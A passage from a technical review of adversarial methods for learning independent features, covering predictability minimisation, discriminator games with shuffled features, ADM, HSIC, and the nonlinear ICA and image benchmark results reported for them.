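The sum with yᵢ measures how much the units vary. It is largest when every unit is 0 for half of the inputs and 1 for the other half. The sum with Pᵢ measures how well each unit can be predicted from the others, and it is zero when knowing the other units never changes a unit's expected value. The encoder is therefore trained to produce units that vary but are hard to predict from one another.

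Schmidhuber gave an example with four inputs and two reversible codes. The totals below are for nine presentations, in which input a appears once, b and c twice each, and d four times.

| Input | Probability | Factorial code | Dependent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/9 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| b | 2/9 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 2/9 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| d | 4/9 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| variation | | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| predictability | | 0.00 | 0.21 |
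| V_C | | 2.00 | 1.90 |

The units of the dependent code vary slightly more, but their predictability lowers V_C by more than the extra variance raises it. The difference in V_C is small, so a training run could easily end with a code that is almost as good as the factorial one.

Schmidhuber conjectured that V_C is always highest for a factorial code if there is one whose units are all binary or constant. The 1992 paper left the general case unproven. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, cites a 1992 proof for binary factorial codes and acknowledges that no proof covers all other kinds of distribution.

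### Why a constant prediction is enough for binary units

The mean of a binary unit is the probability that it equals 1:

E[yᵢ | other units] = P(yᵢ = 1 | other units)

If this value never changes, the probability of 0 never changes either, so the other units carry no information about yᵢ. When this is true of every unit, the joint probability factors one unit at a time:

P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) P(y₂, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) P(y₂) P(y₃, …, yₙ)

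and so on to the last unit. The units are then mutually independent. Each predictor receives all the other units together, so it can also detect dependence that no pair of units shows. For example, if one unit is 1 exactly when two others differ, a nonlinear predictor can learn the rule, but a linear one cannot.

For continuous units, a constant conditional mean guarantees only mean independence, because the rest of the distribution can still depend on the other units. For example, the coordinates of a random point in a disc are dependent, but each has a constant mean given the other. *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* mentions this limit. The game pushes units towards their bounds of 0 and 1, because moving away from a prediction between them increases the error, but the features of most current encoders have no such bounds.

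The preferred version has no decoder or other explicit requirement to keep information. A constant code still scores zero, because its units do not vary. The encoder adds no randomness, so any variation in its units comes from the input. If the units are binary and independent, their information about the input equals the sum of their entropies. The code is not guaranteed to be reversible, however. Schmidhuber also described a version with a decoder that reconstructs the input.

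### Real and shuffled feature vectors

A discriminator compares whole distributions instead of predicting single values. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues used one to train a generator, a network that turns random noise into artificial data such as images. The discriminator estimates the probability that an example came from the training data, and the generator learns to make this estimate wrong. The pair is called a generative adversarial network (GAN).

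Brakel and Bengio (2017), in *Learning Independent Features with Adversarial Nets for Non-linear ICA*, adapted the discriminator to detect dependence. The encoder supplies vectors from the features' joint distribution, and shuffling produces approximate samples from the product of their separate distributions:

1. Encode a batch of N inputs. The result is a table with one row for each input and one column for each feature.
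2. Fill every position of a second table with a value drawn at random from the same column of the first.
3. Give the discriminator rows from both tables, and train it to tell which table each row came from.

Suppose each input has two features, x and x², and four inputs give the real rows (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). The shuffled rows might be (−1, 0), (0, 4), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Each column keeps the same values, but three of the four rows no longer pair a number with its square. A discriminator can learn that (0, 4) never occurs among real rows, because 4 is not the square of 0.

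*Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) instead permutes each column, so every original value appears exactly once. Both procedures need a large batch because a shuffled pair can take both values from the same input. The chance of this is one in four in a batch of four and one in 256 in a batch of 256.

Shuffling ignores any dependence between successive rows, which can matter for time series. Brakel and Bengio therefore also propose a separate generator with one noise variable and one small network for each feature. Its outputs are independent by construction, and it is trained to match the encoder's output as closely as possible.

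The objective of the game is

J = E_real[log D(z)] + E_shuffled[log(1 − D(z))]

where D(z) is the discriminator's estimated probability that z is a real vector. The discriminator maximises J. The encoder and a decoder minimise J + λR, where R is the error in reconstructing the input. An update to the encoder changes both the real and the shuffled vectors, whereas the training data in an ordinary GAN stay fixed. Brakel and Bengio also normalise the features before shuffling them. Without this step, the features could shrink to zero or grow faster than the discriminator can adapt.

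### From a discriminator to total correlation

Let p(z) be the joint density of the features and q(z) the product of their separate densities. At each point z, the discriminator's choice of D contributes

p log D + q log(1 − D)

to the objective. The derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when

D* = p / (p + q)

This is the optimal discriminator. Rearranging gives the density ratio:

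D* / (1 − D*) = p / q

A classifier can therefore estimate the ratio without estimating either density. Kim and Mnih use the average logarithm of this ratio over real vectors, which is the total correlation:

E_real[log(D* / (1 − D*))] = E_real[log(p / q)] = total correlation

For the two yes-or-no features that always agree, each "yes" half the time, the two matching combinations each have probability 1/2 among real vectors and 1/4 among shuffled ones, so D* is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1 bit, which is the correct total correlation. For independent features, D* is 1/2 everywhere, the ratio is 1 and the estimate is zero.

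Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the value of J at the optimal discriminator is

−log 4 + 2 × (Jensen–Shannon divergence of p and q)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, (p + q)/2. It is zero only when p and q are equal. An encoder that reaches the minimum of J, −log 4, therefore produces mutually independent features.

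The Jensen–Shannon divergence and total correlation are both zero only under independence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.31 bits for the two matching features and never exceeds 1 bit, whereas total correlation has no upper limit and is infinite for x and x². In preliminary experiments, Brakel and Bengio found an objective based on total correlation harder to optimise than the usual GAN objectives.

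Kim and Mnih use the total correlation estimate in FactorVAE, a variational autoencoder with an added dependence penalty. The earlier β-VAE increases the weight of a term that pulls the code for each input towards a prior with independent features. Averaged over the data, that term equals the mutual information between input and code plus the divergence of the overall code distribution from the prior, so a larger weight penalises information as well as dependence. FactorVAE leaves that weight unchanged and subtracts γ times the estimated total correlation from the objective.

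They report that training is stable with sufficiently large batches, and attribute this partly to overlap between the real and shuffled distributions, which makes it hard for a strong discriminator to separate the two perfectly. The encoder of a variational autoencoder adds noise to its features, which spreads out the real vectors. In the example of x and x² without noise, the real vectors lie on a curve while the shuffled ones fill an area, so an ideal discriminator is almost never wrong.

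An imperfect discriminator can make the total correlation estimate too low or too high. A discriminator that returned 0.9 for every vector would give an estimate of log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, even for independent features. J is safer because an imperfect discriminator can only make it lower than its maximum, which understates the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

### The dispute over generative adversarial networks

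Predictability minimisation and GANs both train neural networks against each other, and their inventors disagree about how similar they are. Goodfellow and colleagues listed three differences. They wrote that competition is the only training criterion in a GAN but merely supplements another task in predictability minimisation. They added that each predictor outputs a single number, whereas a GAN's generator passes a whole vector to the discriminator. Finally, they described GANs as a minimax game and predictability minimisation as ordinary optimisation of an objective.

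An anonymous reviewer for NIPS, which published the GAN paper, asked how GANs relate to predictability minimisation (PM) and suggested that "inverse PM" might be a suitable name. PM turns structured data into independent codes, and a GAN does the reverse, generating structured data from independent noise. Goodfellow and his co-authors replied that the independent noise was not essential to their method. They also argued that both networks in a GAN share one value function, whereas each network in PM has its own objective.

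In 2020, Schmidhuber rejected the claims that predictability minimisation is not a minimax game and that it only supplements another task. He argued that the encoder maximises what the predictors minimise, and that several experiments used no further objective. The 1992 paper supports him for its preferred version, in which the encoder and predictors both use V_C and the experiments add no other term. It also describes versions with separate terms for variation, reconstruction and predictability, which better fit the description by Goodfellow and colleagues. In either case, a predictor that estimates one number differs from a discriminator that judges a whole vector.

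Schmidhuber also calls GANs a special case of artificial curiosity, a method from 1990. In that method, one network produces actions, another predicts their effects, and the first is rewarded for the second's errors. In a GAN, the action is an artificial example and the effect is whether it belongs to the training data.

A mathematical similarity does not show that one idea led to the other. In the interview *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (Bauman, 2025), Goodfellow traced the discriminator to a conversation with fellow students who wanted to check generated images by comparing average brightness, correlations between pairs of pixels and products of triplets. There were far too many triplets to list, so Goodfellow suggested that a network learn which features to compare. Dependence penalties face the same difficulty, since nobody can list every relation among hundreds of features.

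The later independence methods draw on both traditions. Brakel and Bengio took their discriminator from GANs and named Schmidhuber's 1992 work as a partial inspiration, while De Plaen and colleagues present ADM as a generalisation of predictability minimisation.

### Transforming a feature before predicting it

De Plaen and colleagues first posted ADM in February 2025 and revised it in June 2026. Each feature zᵢ has a predictor φᵢ, which receives all the other features, written z₋ᵢ. It also has a probe network ψᵢ, which transforms zᵢ alone. The predictor estimates the transformed value, so the average error is

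L = (1/d) Σ E[(ψᵢ(zᵢ) − φᵢ(z₋ᵢ))²]

The probes and predictors jointly minimise this error, and the encoder maximises it. The method standardises every probe's output to mean 0 and variance 1. Otherwise a probe could return a constant, which a predictor would match exactly without finding any dependence.

For a random point in a disc, if the probe squares one coordinate, the predictor can estimate the result from the other coordinate, because the square must be small when the other coordinate is near either end of its range.

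The minimum error follows in three steps.

1. Keep the encoder and the probes fixed. The best predictor returns the conditional mean of the transformed feature, E[ψᵢ(zᵢ) | z₋ᵢ]. The total variance is 1, so the remaining error is 1 − Var(E[ψᵢ(zᵢ) | z₋ᵢ]). The subtracted term is the share of variance that the other features explain.
2. Relate this share to correlation. For any function g, the covariance of ψᵢ(zᵢ) with g(z₋ᵢ) equals the covariance of its conditional mean with g(z₋ᵢ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The correlation of ψᵢ(zᵢ) with g(z₋ᵢ) therefore cannot exceed the standard deviation of the conditional mean, and it reaches that value when g is the conditional mean. The explained share is thus the square of the highest correlation possible with this probe.
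3. Choose the best probe. The highest correlation over all transformations on both sides is the maximal correlation, so the error becomes

minimum error for feature i = 1 − mCor²(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)

With ideal probes and predictors, the encoder can raise the average of these errors to at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if every maximal correlation is zero. Each feature is then independent of all the others together, so the joint distribution factors one feature at a time, as it did for binary units, and the features are mutually independent.

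The maximal correlation for the disc is 1/3, so the error is 8/9 with ideal probes and 1 without them. For two jointly Gaussian features with correlation ρ, the error is 1 − ρ². When x₃ is the sum of x₁ and x₂ modulo 1, the error is zero for all three features, because any two determine the third. In the rare cases where no best pair of transformations exists, the networks can approach the minimum but never reach it.

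The probes help only with features that can take more than two values. Any function of a binary feature is also a linear function of it, so standardising the probe's output returns the standardised feature, perhaps with the opposite sign. Predictability minimisation can therefore detect every kind of dependence among binary units without probes.

### Keeping the adversary up to date

All three games require an adversary that responds to changes in the encoder. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.5. The best linear prediction of z₁ is then 0.5z₂, with a mean squared error of 0.75. If the predictor stays fixed while the encoder changes the correlation to ρ, the error becomes 1.25 − ρ. Removing the correlation raises the error to 1.25, but changing it to −1 raises the error to 2.25. The encoder therefore gains more from a perfect negative correlation than from no correlation,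 until the predictor adapts and its error falls to zero.

ADM therefore alternates between two kinds of update:

1. For k steps, keep the encoder fixed and adjust the probes and predictors to reduce the error.
2. For one step, keep the probes and predictors fixed and adjust the encoder to increase the error, along with its work on the main task.

De Plaen and colleagues set k between 1 and 16 and, in their image experiments, gave the adversary a learning rate two to four times the encoder's. *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* uses similar alternating passes, with five rounds of predictor training before each encoder update. It also describes a faster version that updates both at once but warns that this could make training unstable. The predictors in those experiments had a learning rate ten times the encoder's.

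ADM standardises the probe outputs, and also standardises the features before they enter the probes and predictors. Standardising the features is optional but made training slightly faster. It also makes the dependence penalty insensitive to the features' original scale, so their variance could drift towards zero and cause numerical errors. ADM prevents this with a variance floor, which penalises the encoder whenever a feature's variance falls below 1.

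Running a separate predictor for each of 512 features would be slow, so the method combines them into one large network and blocks the connections that would let a predictor receive its own target as input. The default networks are small, with 32 hidden units in each predictor and 16 in each probe.

De Plaen and colleagues trained on ImageNet without the probes. Without probes, the game is a standardised form of predictability minimisation, in which even ideal predictors guarantee only mean independence. The theorem on mutual independence therefore does not apply to the ImageNet encoder.

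### Ideal networks and real ones

The theorems describe the best solution of each game but do not guarantee that training reaches it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a GAN converges if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generator's distribution can change freely in small steps. They acknowledged that the proof does not cover real networks, where training changes parameters rather than the distribution itself. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the standard guarantees for minimax problems fail for neural networks and that training can cycle.

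The convergence proof also does not carry over directly to the discriminator game for independence, even with ideal networks. It relies on convexity, which means that the value halfway between two solutions is never higher than the average of their values. Dependence, measured by total correlation, is not a convex function of the joint distribution. For example, if one encoder's two binary features are always (0, 0) and another's are always (1, 1), both encoders have zero dependence, because constants are independent. But an equal mixture of their two distributions has 1 bit of total correlation.

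Convergence proofs for GANs whose two networks learn at different speeds come closer to real training. Schmidhuber cites these proofs and argues that they also apply to predictability minimisation. They show that training can converge to a stable equilibrium, which may be worse than the global optimum.

The assumption of unlimited capacity also conflicts with limited data, because unrestricted functions can perfectly fit any finite sample without repeated values. A very large adversary could therefore lead to false detection of dependence. With a small adversary, the prediction error can reach 1, or the discriminator output 1/2, even though complicated relations remain.

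### A kernel measure without an adversary

The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005, measures nonlinear dependence without training an adversary. Its calculation follows the same steps as distance covariance, but the two tables hold similarities instead of distances. A function called a kernel gives the similarity of two values. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

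k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2σ²)

With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, the result is zero only when x and y are independent. As with distance covariance, either variable can be a vector.

An encoder can minimise HSIC by gradient descent, which avoids an outdated adversary. However, as De Plaen and colleagues point out, the effect depends on the kernel. If σ is very large, the centred similarities are almost proportional to products of the centred values, and HSIC is nearly proportional to the squared covariance. HSIC then fails to detect the dependence between x and x². If σ is very small, every value resembles only itself, so the tables look almost the same for any data without repeated values. Choosing σ is therefore somewhat like choosing the size of an adversary. Brakel and Bengio wrote in 2017 that kernel methods had worked well for linear ICA, but that they knew of no tests on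 more general nonlinear problems.

### How close the games come to Barlow's goal

Barlow wanted a reversible code with independent units, but he could only search all possible codes when the input was tiny. Adversarial methods replace this search with gradient descent, which works on encoders with hundreds of continuous features.

| Method | How it measures dependence | Result for independent features | Guarantee in the ideal case |
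|---|---|---|---|
| predictability minimisation | predicts each unit from the others | every prediction equals the unit's average | mutual independence for binary units, mean independence for continuous ones |
| discriminator game | compares real and shuffled vectors | output of 1/2 everywhere | mutual independence |
| ADM | predicts a transformed feature from the others | error of 1 for every feature | mutual independence |
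| HSIC | compares two tables of similarities | 0 | independence of the two variables compared |

Barlow and colleagues searched among reversible codes for the one with the smallest sum of entropies. *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* contrasts this with searching among independent codes for one that is reversible. The two searches can give different answers when no factorial code exists. For four inputs with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum of entropies is lowest for a code with three fibres, one for each rare input. When one of those fibres fires, the other two must be silent, so they are easy to predict. Predictability minimisation therefore favours a two-fibre code, for which the ideal predictors have a larger total squared error (0.28, compared with 0.26 for three fibres).

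Predictability minimisation also rewards units that are active half the time, which conflicts with Barlow's later preference for sparse codes. With an ideal adversary, the discriminator game and ADM neither favour nor penalise sparsity, because an invertible change to a single feature does not affect their measures of dependence. None of these methods therefore produces the sparse, independent code Barlow eventually wanted unless the designer adds another objective.

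Barlow required the code to be reversible, but the dependence terms in the discriminator game and ADM do not make it so. Brakel and Bengio add a decoder for this purpose, while ADM relies on whatever task it is combined with.

Predictability minimisation and ADM treat surplus features differently. Predictability minimisation can leave an unneeded binary unit constant, which satisfies independence and shortens the code. ADM's variance floor discourages constant features, so the encoder has to use each one to represent something. It can split a single factor across several independent features, as when four binary features encode an integer from 1 to 16.

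None of the three games identifies the true sources of an unrestricted nonlinear mixture without extra assumptions, as De Plaen and colleagues acknowledge. Brakel and Bengio build in one such assumption for post-nonlinear mixtures, which combine the sources linearly and then apply a separate nonlinear function to each observed signal. Their decoder has the same structure, so it can reconstruct the data only by mixing the features in that way.

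## Separation tests with known sources

Researchers can check a separation method directly if they make the mixtures themselves. They choose independent source signals, mix them with a known function and train the method on the mixtures alone. Then they compare its outputs with the sources. Brakel and Bengio score the match in three steps:

1. Calculate the absolute correlation of every output with every source.
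2. Try every way of pairing outputs with sources.
3. Report the average correlation of the best pairing.

The score ignores order, scale and sign, which ICA cannot recover. It can be high even for a method that leaves the mixtures unchanged. In the earlier example with observations 2s₁ + s₂ and s₁ + 2s₂, each observation has a correlation of 0.89 with its dominant source. Whitening makes the observations uncorrelated but lowers the score to 0.71, because each whitened signal contains both sources in equal parts. A method's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of the raw mixtures.

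The score can also understate how well the sources were separated, because nonlinear ICA can at best recover each source up to an invertible transformation. If an output is the cube of a source that is uniform between −1 and 1, the separation is perfect, but the correlation is only 0.92.

Since the researchers make the sources independent, these tests measure whether training can find independent sources when they exist. They provide no evidence that photographs or other natural data consist of such sources.

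### Binary codes with a known answer

*Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* reports the earliest tests of an adversarial method. An encoder received 4 or 16 different patterns and had to find a factorial binary code for them. In some experiments, each pattern had its own input line. In others, the patterns were binary numbers, with one input line per digit. Each experiment consisted of ten runs.

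| Patterns | Input format | Output units | Runs that found a factorial code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, equally likely | one line per pattern | 2 | 8 |
| 4, equally likely | binary numbers | 2 | 10 |
| 16, equally likely | one line per pattern | 4 | 1 |
| 16, equally likely | binary numbers | 4 | 9 |
| 4, unequal | binary numbers | 2 | 7 |
| 4, unequal | one line per pattern | 2 | fewer than 5 |

The results for binary numbers are limited evidence that the method can separate sources, because the digits were already independent. This is true both when all patterns are equally likely and when their probabilities are 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9. In the second case, each digit is 1 with probability 2/3, and both are 1 with probability 4/9, which is 2/3 × 2/3. The encoder could have succeeded by copying its input, but in three of the ten runs its final code gave different patterns the same output.

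The runs with 16 separate lines are a harder test. One run found a factorial code, four produced 15 different outputs for the 16 patterns, and the other five produced only 12 or 13. The input format may not explain all of the difference from the runs with binary numbers because, for equally likely patterns, the runs with separate lines alternated between training the predictors and training the encoder, while those with binary numbers updated both at once.

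Schmidhuber saw a trade-off in using spare output units, which can make it easier to preserve information but harder to find a factorial code. With four equally likely patterns on separate lines, seven runs found a factorial code when there was one spare unit, and five did when there were two. In these runs the spare units ended up constant. The other runs still gave every pattern its own code, but the units were dependent.

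Schmidhuber called these "toy-experiments" and suggested restarting from different initial weights until a run succeeds. Success is easy to recognise with a handful of binary patterns, by counting how often each code occurs, but much harder to recognise with continuous signals.

### Mixed signals and voices

Brakel and Bengio tested their discriminator game on two sets of sources. One set had six synthetic signals: a square wave, three signals based on sine waves, and two kinds of random noise. The other had a man's voice, a woman's voice and noise, each lasting about two seconds. They mixed the sources in three ways:

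- The linear task multiplied the sources by a random matrix.
- The post-nonlinear task then applied a nonlinear function to each mixture separately. For the audio, these functions were tanh(x), (x + x³)/2 and eˣ.
- The multilayer task, used only with the synthetic signals, turned six sources into 24 observations with two random matrices, each followed by tanh. No theorem guarantees that the sources are identifiable here, but the extra observations make it more likely.

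The standard comparison is FastICA, a linear algorithm that searches for the least Gaussian directions in whitened data. For post-nonlinear mixtures, the researchers also trained PNLMISEP, an extension of infomax designed for such mixtures. The adversarial model had two versions, one that shuffled the features to get independent samples and one that used a separate generator. Where a cell below has two scores, the first is for the settings the researchers chose with their selection rule, and the second is for the settings that scored best against the true sources.

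| Task | Raw mixtures | FastICA | PNLMISEP | Adversarial, shuffling | Adversarial, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| synthetic, linear | 0.528 | 0.9998 | – | 0.9987 / 0.9994 | 0.9996 / 0.9996 |
| synthetic, post-nonlinear | 0.617 | 0.833 | 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.988 | 0.710 / 0.980 |
| synthetic, multilayer | – | 0.917 | – | 0.967 / 0.983 | 0.977 / 0.986 |
| audio, linear | 0.534 | 1.0 | – | 0.9996 / 1.0 | 0.9996 / 1.0 |
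| audio, post-nonlinear | 0.655 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.993 / 0.995 | 0.936 / 0.992 |

The adversarial model and FastICA both solve the linear tasks almost perfectly, but FastICA needs far less computation. On the post-nonlinear tasks, the version with shuffling is clearly better than FastICA. It does worse than the specialised baseline on the synthetic signals and better on the audio. The difference on the audio is 0.036, which is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation of 0.047 between runs. The adversarial model's standard deviation is 0.002.

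Small differences between high scores can matter. The square of a correlation is the fraction of variance that two signals share, so a score of 0.979 leaves about 4% of a typical output's variance unexplained by its source. A score of 0.992 leaves 1.6% unexplained, and a score of 0.71 leaves about half.

The model's structure contributed to these results. For the post-nonlinear tasks, Brakel and Bengio used a flexible encoder and a decoder that could only compute post-nonlinear functions. A constrained encoder with a flexible decoder did not work well. They also could not separate the signals when they matched the features to a fixed uniform or Gaussian distribution instead of to shuffled features. Doing so forces every feature to follow a particular distribution, which the true sources may not follow.

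### Choosing a model without knowing the sources

A user with real recordings cannot compute the separation score, because the sources are unknown. Brakel and Bengio found that the model with the lowest loss on held-out data was typically not good at separating the signals, so this loss is not a reliable substitute for the score. For example, the discriminator may diverge during training and stop detecting dependence. The adversarial part of the loss is then very low even though the features are dependent.

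They instead used agreement between runs to choose settings. For each combination of settings, such as learning rate and number of hidden units, they trained five models that differed only in random seed. They discarded the models that diverged and picked the settings whose held-out losses varied least. They suggest that good models may all converge to similar solutions, while bad ones fail in different ways.

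The rule worked well for the version with shuffling, where it chose settings that scored at most 0.016 below the best. It failed for the version with a generator on the synthetic post-nonlinear task, where it chose settings that scored 0.71 although others scored 0.98. That version could solve the task, but a user without the true sources would not have known which model to trust.

Agreement is also weak evidence in principle. The rule compares only losses, and two models can have the same loss but different features. Darmois's construction shows that even a model with the best possible loss may not recover the true sources when the mixing function is unrestricted.

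### Low dependence without the right sources

In *Non-linear ICA based on Cramer-Wold metric*, Spurek, Nowak and colleagues (2019) retested the adversarial model on the synthetic multilayer task and compared it with two models that have no adversary. One, like the adversarial model, compares real feature vectors with shuffled ones, but it uses a fixed formula, the Cramer–Wold distance, instead of a discriminator. The other minimises the distance correlation between pairs of features. The table also gives the average distance correlation remaining between the outputs.

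| Method | Score, nonlinear mixture | Remaining dependence, nonlinear mixture | Score, linear mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial | 0.984 | 0.0027 | 0.891 |
| Cramer–Wold | 0.970 | 0.0017 | 0.781 |
| distance correlation | 0.303 | 0.0000 | 0.251 |
| FastICA | 0.893 | 0.0017 | 0.9997 |

The Cramer–Wold model did almost as well as the adversarial model on the nonlinear mixture, so Spurek and colleagues concluded that adversarial training was not the main reason for the adversarial model's success. Comparing real and shuffled vectors may matter more than the network used to compare them.

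Lower dependence did not mean better separation. FastICA's outputs were less dependent on each other than the adversarial model's, but they matched the sources less well. The distance-correlation model removed all measurable dependence but recovered almost nothing of the sources. Its training objective multiplies dependence by reconstruction error, so removing all dependence brings the objective to its minimum of zero, however poor the reconstruction.

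On the linear mixture, the adversarial model scored 0.891, far below the 0.9987 that Brakel and Bengio reported for their linear task. They used a linear encoder and decoder for that task, whereas Spurek and colleagues kept the nonlinear networks. Most of the difference probably comes from not building the linearity of the mixture into the model.

Spurek and colleagues also mixed real pictures, so the sources were natural but the researchers still controlled the mixing. In nonlinear mixtures of 2 to 20 pictures, the adversarial model scored between 0.67 and 0.78, about 0.1 above the raw mixtures. Even when the mixture was linear, FastICA scored only 0.75 to 0.92, possibly because the pictures were not independent of one another. For example, many outdoor photographs are brighter at the top.

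*WICA* (2020) also compared the adversarial model with FastICA on mixed images, with less consistent results. In one setting, the adversarial model scored below FastICA for two images (0.63 against 0.97) but above it for ten (0.84 against 0.77).

### Estimating mutual information with a network

Hlynsson and Wiskott (2019), in *Learning gradient-based ICA by neurally estimating mutual information*, replaced the discriminator with a network M that estimates how much information each output shares with all the others. For output zᵢ, the estimate is

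Lᵢ = E_real[M(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)] − log E_shuffled[exp M(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

where the shuffled samples pair zᵢ with the other outputs from a different moment. M learns to make the sum of these estimates as large as possible, and the encoder learns to make it small. Take two yes-or-no features that always agree, each "yes" half the time. M can return 0 for matching values and a very large negative number for the rest. The average over real pairs is then 0, the average of exp M over shuffled pairs is 1/2, and −log₂(1/2) gives the correct answer of 1 bit.

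With exact averages, this estimate cannot exceed the true mutual information. If M returns the same number for every pair, the estimate is zero. The total correlation estimate in FactorVAE, by contrast, can exceed the true value. A poor M can still underestimate the dependence, and the encoder may then stop too early.

Hlynsson and Wiskott tested their method on a linear mixture of a noisy sine wave, a square wave and a sawtooth. The encoder was linear and ended in a layer that whitened its outputs. After each pass through the data to train the encoder, they trained M for seven passes. The recovered signals looked as good as FastICA's, but training took longer. They reported no numerical score.

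They considered the whitening layer essential. As in classical ICA, whitening left only a rotation to find, so the neural estimate was needed only for the last part of a problem that FastICA already solves. The experiment shows that the estimate provides a usable gradient, but it is little evidence of how well the method would work for encoders with hundreds of features.

### Newer methods without an adversary

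*Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates total correlation from tables of similarities between data points, much as HSIC measures dependence between pairs of variables. In 90 trials with noisy mixtures of three simple images, the network's outputs had an average correlation of 0.89 with the sources, compared with 0.84 for both FastICA and infomax. On strongly nonlinear mixtures, the network recovered the sources only partially, with some details distorted or missing.

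An advantage of 0.05 over FastICA could depend partly on how the researchers set up FastICA, which, like infomax, needs a function that suits the distribution of the sources. Watts and Manton (2026) note in *FastICA with Learned Scores from the Empirical Characteristic Function* that a wrong guess can greatly reduce accuracy. Their version estimates the function from the data, and its error stays close to that of the best fixed function.

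*Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (Liu, 2025) uses the order of the observations. Its method requires that the other signals do not help predict a missing value in one signal once the rest of that signal is known. To measure violations, it shuffles blocks, each made up of a value and its neighbours in time, separately for each signal. It then moves the outputs in small steps that reduce the total correlation between whole signals, and measures violations again after each step.

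In one test, the sources were two Gaussian signals in which each value depended on the previous seven. FastICA could not fully separate even linear mixtures of them and scored 0.87 to 0.90. AMUSE, a linear method from 1991 that uses correlations over time, separated the linear mixtures exactly. After 20 steps of nonlinear mixing, Liu's method scored 0.93 and AMUSE 0.91. The variational autoencoder with an auxiliary variable did not exceed 0.2 at any strength of nonlinear mixing, although it has an identifiability theorem.

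The advantage was larger for nonlinear mixtures of three speech recordings, where the new method scored about 0.93, AMUSE 0.85 to 0.88, and FastICA 0.72 to 0.74. None of Liu's experiments had more than three sources.

Researchers must also choose sources that can be recovered. Liu made the two Gaussian signals depend on their pasts in different ways, because with the same dependence every rotation of them would have been another valid solution, and no method could have reliably recovered the originals.

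### Uncorrelated or independent components

De Plaen and colleagues use a small example to show how an independence penalty can change what a representation keeps. Let v₁ and v₂ be independent factors, each uniform between −√3 and √3, so that both have variance 1. The encoder receives three inputs:

x₁ = 5v₁, x₂ = 3 cos(2πv₁/√3), x₃ = v₂

The three inputs have variances of 25, 4.5 and 1 and are uncorrelated. Even x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, because the cosine is the same for v₁ and −v₁. The task is to reduce the inputs to two features.

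Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the uncorrelated features with the most variance, so it keeps x₁ and x₂, which are both functions of v₁, and loses v₂. ADM's penalty rules out this pair because a nonlinear predictor can calculate x₂ from x₁.

| | PCA | Reconstruction with ADM's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| inputs kept | x₁ and x₂ | x₁ and x₃ |
| variance kept | 29.5 | 26 |
| distance correlation between features | about 0.25 | about 0.008 |
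| reconstruction error | 1 | about 4.5 |
| factors represented | v₁ | v₁ and v₂ |

De Plaen and colleagues trained a linear encoder and decoder for 5,000 steps, with 512 new observations at each step, and obtained the solution in the right-hand column. In two separate controls, they penalised covariance instead and restricted the adversary to linear predictors. Both controls chose the same inputs as PCA, so the different solution was due to the nonlinear predictors. The reconstruction error of 4.5 comes from x₂, which the linear decoder cannot calculate from x₁. A nonlinear decoder could, so the features x₁ and x₃ contain all the information in the three inputs.

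The result depends on the weights in the training objective. The penalty had a weight of 1 and the reconstruction error a weight of 0.02. With an ideal adversary, the penalty is 1 for PCA's redundant pair, x₁ and x₂, and 0 for the independent pair, x₁ and x₃. The total loss is 1.02 for the redundant pair and 0.09 for the independent pair. If both weights were 1, the totals would be 2 and 4.5, and training would favour the redundant pair.

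The example is also easier than separating a mixture because two of the three inputs are already the factors, apart from scale, so the encoder only has to select them. De Plaen and colleagues describe the discriminator game as unstable and say that ADM converges systematically, but they do not compare the two methods on mixed signals.

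## Experiments on images with known factors of variation

Researchers can control the factors behind an image, just as they can control the sources of a mixed signal. They choose an object's shape, colour, size and position, a graphics program draws it, and the encoder receives only the pixels. They then test whether the encoder represents each factor with a separate feature. This is harder than separating a few signals because thousands of pixels depend on the factors in complicated, nonlinear ways.

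| Dataset | Images | Factors (number of values) |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 | shape (3), size (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) |
| Shapes3D | 480,000 | shape (4), size (8), viewing angle (15), and the colours of floor, wall and object (10 each) |
| Clevr-4 | 100,000 | shape, texture, colour and number of objects (10 each) |

dSprites and Shapes3D contain every combination of values exactly once, so their factors are exactly independent. Another common dataset, MPI3D, includes photographs of a real robot arm in controlled positions.

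### Total correlation in the variational autoencoder

Most of these experiments use a variational autoencoder. Its encoder gives each feature a mean and a variance for every image x. Training draws a random code z from the Gaussians with those means and variances, and a decoder rebuilds the image from z. The two networks maximise the average over all images of

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

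KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q(z | x) is the code distribution for one image, and p(z) is the prior, usually a set of independent standard Gaussians. The term with log p(x | z) measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image. The KL term penalises code distributions that differ from the prior, but the encoder must produce such distributions to describe a particular image.

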